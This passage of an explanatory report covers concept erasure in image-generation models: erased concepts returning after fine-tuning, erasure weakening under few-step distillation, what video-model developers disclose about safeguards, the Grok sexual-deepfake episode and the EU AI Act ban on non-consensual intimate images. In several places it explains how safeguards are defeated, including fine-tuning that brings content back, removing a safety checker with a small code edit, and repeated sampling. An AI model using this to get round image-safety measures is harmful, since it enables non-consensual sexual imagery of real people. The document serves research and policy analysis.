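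The researchers tested the method on Van Gogh's style and golf balls, but not on nudity. They used the sequence of ten harmless concepts and the double threshold from George and colleagues.

| Erased model | Revival without hardening | Revival with hardening |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, other layers, Van Gogh | Stage 6 | None |
| ESD, other layers, golf ball | Stage 1 | Stage 4 |
| ESD, cross-attention, golf ball | Stage 4 | Stage 4 |

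In the first row, the highest detection rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the 30% threshold. The paper's percentages for this style mostly fit counts out of 21 images. If that was the sample size, one more image detected as Van Gogh would have counted as a revival. The golf-ball result is also uncertain, because George and colleagues found that the same kind of model without hardening revived after the fourth concept, about as late as the hardened model here. The two groups' results differ even more for UCE. George and colleagues detected golf balls in 1% of its images after erasure, while Aladawi and colleagues detected them in 80% and so treated the erasure as a failure.

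Protecting objects that look like a golf ball, such as pearls, marbles and eggs, delayed the golf ball's return until stage 4, while protecting other sports balls delayed it only until stage 2. Visual similarity seems to matter more than shared category, which may be useful to other methods. For nudity, the equivalent might be protecting swimwear or bare shoulders rather than other kinds of adult content, but nobody has tried this.

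### Compressing a model to draw in a few steps

Developers often train a finished model further to make it faster. In few-step distillation, a copy called the student learns to produce in one to four steps what the original, the teacher, produces in several dozen. Most research on erasure used the slower models. *Haste Makes Waste?* reports that the fast versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were often less safe than their teachers, and that the rate of unsafe images rose consistently as the number of steps fell.

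Erasure also suppressed unsafe content less well in the students than in the slow models, whether the researchers erased the concept from the student, erased it from the teacher before distillation, or transferred the teacher's edit to the student. A developer who erases nudity and then distills the model therefore can't assume that the earlier test results still hold.

The weight changes from distillation are mostly at right angles to those from erasure, so distillation does not appear to simply push the weights back along the path of the erasure, as harmless fine-tuning seems to do. The researchers found two other causes. First, students are more fragile, so a slight change to the weights or to the half-finished picture can alter the next step drastically, and with only four steps there is little opportunity to correct an error. Second, many students have classifier-free guidance trained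 into their weights, which rotates and lengthens the difference between predictions with and without a word. ESD builds its target from that difference, so it trains the student towards the wrong prediction.

DICE keeps ESD's loss but changes the training data. It uses a frozen copy of the student to generate a finished image of the concept, then mixes that image with noise by linear interpolation, as in distillation, rather than stopping the student partway through generation. A second loss term keeps harmless outputs close to the student's original ones. On the fast version of FLUX, DICE cut the rate of unsafe images to 4.6%, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method.

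A user would need to generate about 64 images for a 95% chance of getting an unsafe one at the lower rate, compared with 18 at the higher rate. Repeated attempts are quick because these models take only four denoising steps per image. Sixty-four images take 256 steps, about as many as five images from the slower FLUX model at its default of 50 steps each.

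## What developers disclose and what EU law requires

Most research on erasure uses models that others released, so it shows what developers could do before a release rather than what they actually do. To learn what developers do, Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports of ten open-weight families of video models. Most erasure research concerns image models, but the same algorithms work on video models. They chose general-purpose models from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on a large model-sharing platform, as of October 2025. The table shows how many developers mentioned each measure.

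| Measure | In a technical report | Only by email | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering explicit training data | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Erasure or other suppression after training | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Tests for explicit output | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Tests for explicit output after fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In a staged release, the developer first gives limited access, watches for misuse and fixes what it can before publishing the weights.

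Only Alibaba's report describes filtering, and it does so in a single sentence. Nvidia's report on its Cosmos model describes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce sexual content or child sexual abuse material. The developers of CogVideoX were the only ones of the ten to answer the researchers' questions. Both entries in the email column come from their one brief reply, which didn't specify their procedures. Five of the ten licences prohibit non-consensual intimate images, but a developer has no practical way to enforce a licence against someone running a private copy.

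The researchers read only English documents, so they may have missed measures reported in other languages. Developers may also have taken measures they didn't report. Disclosure is also a poor guide to how people use a model. Alibaba's model is popular for explicit video despite the filtering. The developers of Mochi 1 reported no measures, yet its share of search hits in explicit forums was a twentieth of its share in ordinary ones. They may have filtered without saying so, or people may have preferred other models for unrelated reasons. Kamachee and colleagues point out that a company that describes its safeguards gives critics something to examine, so without outside pressure most companies have a reason not to describe theirs.

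The lack of tests after fine-tuning is the most serious gap for open weights. Modified versions account for much of the misuse, and even training on harmless data can bring erased content back. Testing only the original model with prompts therefore misses much of the risk. Some developers of other open-weight models fine-tune them adversarially before release, so such tests are feasible.

Image-model developers have sometimes disclosed more, as Stability AI did when it announced its filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0. For DALL-E 2, the image generator it launched in April 2022, OpenAI reported filtering explicit images from the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, checking the finished images and suspending users. Researchers still got some explicit content out of it, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully on a large scale to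 make intimate images of particular people. OpenAI also kept the weights private, so this can't be attributed to the training filter alone.

### Grok's closed weights

Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent abuse by itself. Its developer, xAI, deliberately allowed its video generator to produce explicit content, which is unusual among leading closed models. In November 2025 the generator still looked less prone to misuse than Alibaba's model and Stable Video Diffusion, the two open models that came up most often in explicit forums. Kamachee and colleagues found that it accounted for 12.7% of the explicit discussions in their Reddit sample and a larger share of the ordinary ones.

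In late December, people began using Grok's image-editing feature on a large scale to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. One researcher counted 7,751 such images in one hour on 8 January 2026. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Grok contributed to millions of explicit images, some of minors. Even at the peak rate, two million images would take about eleven days to make. The total is possible if heavy use lasted long enough, but it may include pictures that were suggestive rather than explicit. One well-known example showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini.

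An operator with private weights can tighten its safeguards for every user at once, but that doesn't help if the operator chooses weak settings. NBC News reported that X limited some of the images after the backlash but Grok would still generate them.

Soon after the outcry, on 20 January 2026, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says* that the European Commission was considering banning such images through the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

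### What the ban covers

The ban became law in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, and those that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent.

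The ban's provision on child sexual abuse material exempts activities that national law permits, which can include criminal investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban. Such testing could supply missing evidence, since Creţu and colleagues had to judge their filter by pictures of children wearing glasses. However, the exemption doesn't give researchers general permission.

For intimate images of adults, the ban applies only if the person looks realistic, whether or not the setting does. It would cover a lifelike nude of a real politician on the Moon, but not a cartoonish one. It also excludes nudes of people who don't exist, medical images, and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. The last exclusion seems to apply to the bikini picture of Busch, although images like it helped bring about the ban.

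The law therefore targets nudity combined with an identifiable person, so a developer that erases all nudity suppresses more than the law requires. But it is difficult to block real people while keeping nude figures. Erasing a list of names won't help if the user supplies a photograph, which already contains the likeness. Kamachee and colleagues note that a model needs the same or very similar abilities to generate consensual and non-consensual images, and the weights contain no information about consent. The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the rules, call for services meant to produce intimate images of real people to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

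### General image generators and adequate safeguards

The rule also covers general image generators. Under recital 12, a company may not release a system intended to make the prohibited material, or a general system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Developing the technical ability remains legal. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the prohibited material, so someone who draws landscapes with a badly protected generator or gets a prohibited image by accident does not break it.

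The recital's examples of safeguards include several of the places for a limit described at the start:

| Place | Examples in the recital |
|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Data cleaning, refusal training |
| Prompts and finished pictures | Safe prompt design, prompt guardrails, content classification, filters, output controls |
| The service around the model | Usage restrictions, abuse detection, procedures for reporting and acting on abuse |

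A company may choose among these measures, and the recital doesn't mention concept erasure. The closest item is refusal training, but that term comes from chatbots, which can decline a request, while a diffusion model with a concept erased draws something else. Since the list is only illustrative, erasure could presumably count too.

Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited material. The recital gives no detection rate, benchmark or number of attempts. Even a model that rarely generates such material will usually do so if someone keeps trying, and it is debatable whether that makes the outcome "reproducible".

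The available benchmarks would also be weak evidence of compliance. Most measure nudity of any kind in pictures generated from text, whereas nudification services start from a photograph of a real person. A low rate of detected nudity on I2P doesn't show that a model won't generate a nude image of someone from an uploaded photograph.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The percentage is larger for any company with a turnover above €500 million. National authorities share enforcement with the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, when one corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very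 large platforms, so it would probably handle a case like Grok's instead of a national regulator.

### Open weights under the adequacy test

The safeguards must also account for workarounds that a company could reasonably foresee, but only those that work "without significant technical modification". This condition is important for open-weight models. Rewriting a prompt involves no modification, and switching off a safety checker takes a small edit to the code. A company that publishes its weights with a removable filter as the only safeguard would therefore have trouble arguing that the filter is adequate.

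Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it changes the weights but can take little money or effort. The 2,500 steps that the relearning-resistant method GIFT withstood would cost about $10 in computing time, and someone who downloads a finished adapter doesn't have to train anything. If all fine-tuning counts as significant, a developer could comply with an erasure that withstands prompts but disappears after a short round of training. Otherwise, developers of open models may need erasure that resists relearning, and no published method makes relearning nearly as expensive as training a model from scratch.

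The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies already face fines under the bans while the guidelines are in draft. The final version could clarify how the bans treat ordinary fine-tuning and what evidence a developer needs for a measure inside the model.

When people get around a safeguard, the recital requires the company to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released, with some allowance for open-source releases. A developer of open weights can publish a better version but can't recall the copies already in circulation, while the operator of a web service can follow up reports of misuse and change the model the same day.

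### Too hard to enforce, or too hard on open source

Critics who want stronger enforcement focus first on the websites. In October 2026, for *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 sites known for deepfake pornography or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found links to such content for 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. The links varied in seriousness. For eight members, all women, the researchers found manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that showed their biography or portrait beside links to undressing tools, and some of the remaining results were search entries whose content may never have existed.

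Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU's rules apply only after the harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. They also argue that the strictest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small, often foreign sites. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the pages that lead people to undressing tools, and they want duties for app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

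Early signs support the concern about enforcement. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began to apply. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed a regulator, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short to judge a law, but sites outside the EU face little risk of enforcement by countries that don't yet have a regulator. The Commission did use its powers over large platforms that day to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps on their services.

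Pressure on one company can also move the problem to another platform. Kamachee and colleagues report that a large model-sharing platform banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to another platform, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. An authority can enforce a ban on releasing such systems only against uploaders it can identify.

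Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to create and to force at least the large companies to think more about safeguards. If he is right, the ban will work best on companies with assets in Europe and a reputation to lose. These include Grok's operator but few of the small sites.

Before lawmakers settled the final text, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a brief from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but asked for careful limits so that it wouldn't affect legitimate uses. The final recitals partly address this by excluding artistic nudes, medical images and consensual material.

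Developers of open models have a more specific reason for concern, because they can't watch how people use their weights and no known measure survives every kind of further training. If adequate protection meant protection against any modification, nobody could lawfully release the weights of a capable image model in the EU. That would also end the benefits Kamachee and colleagues see in open weights, such as independent safety research and less concentration of power in a few companies. The wording about significant modification seems to rule out such a strict reading, but a small developer may not want to risk a fine on that interpretation while the guidelines are still a draft. Kamachee and colleagues favour more safeguards for open models but warn that some, such as staged release, burden academics and small developers more than large companies.
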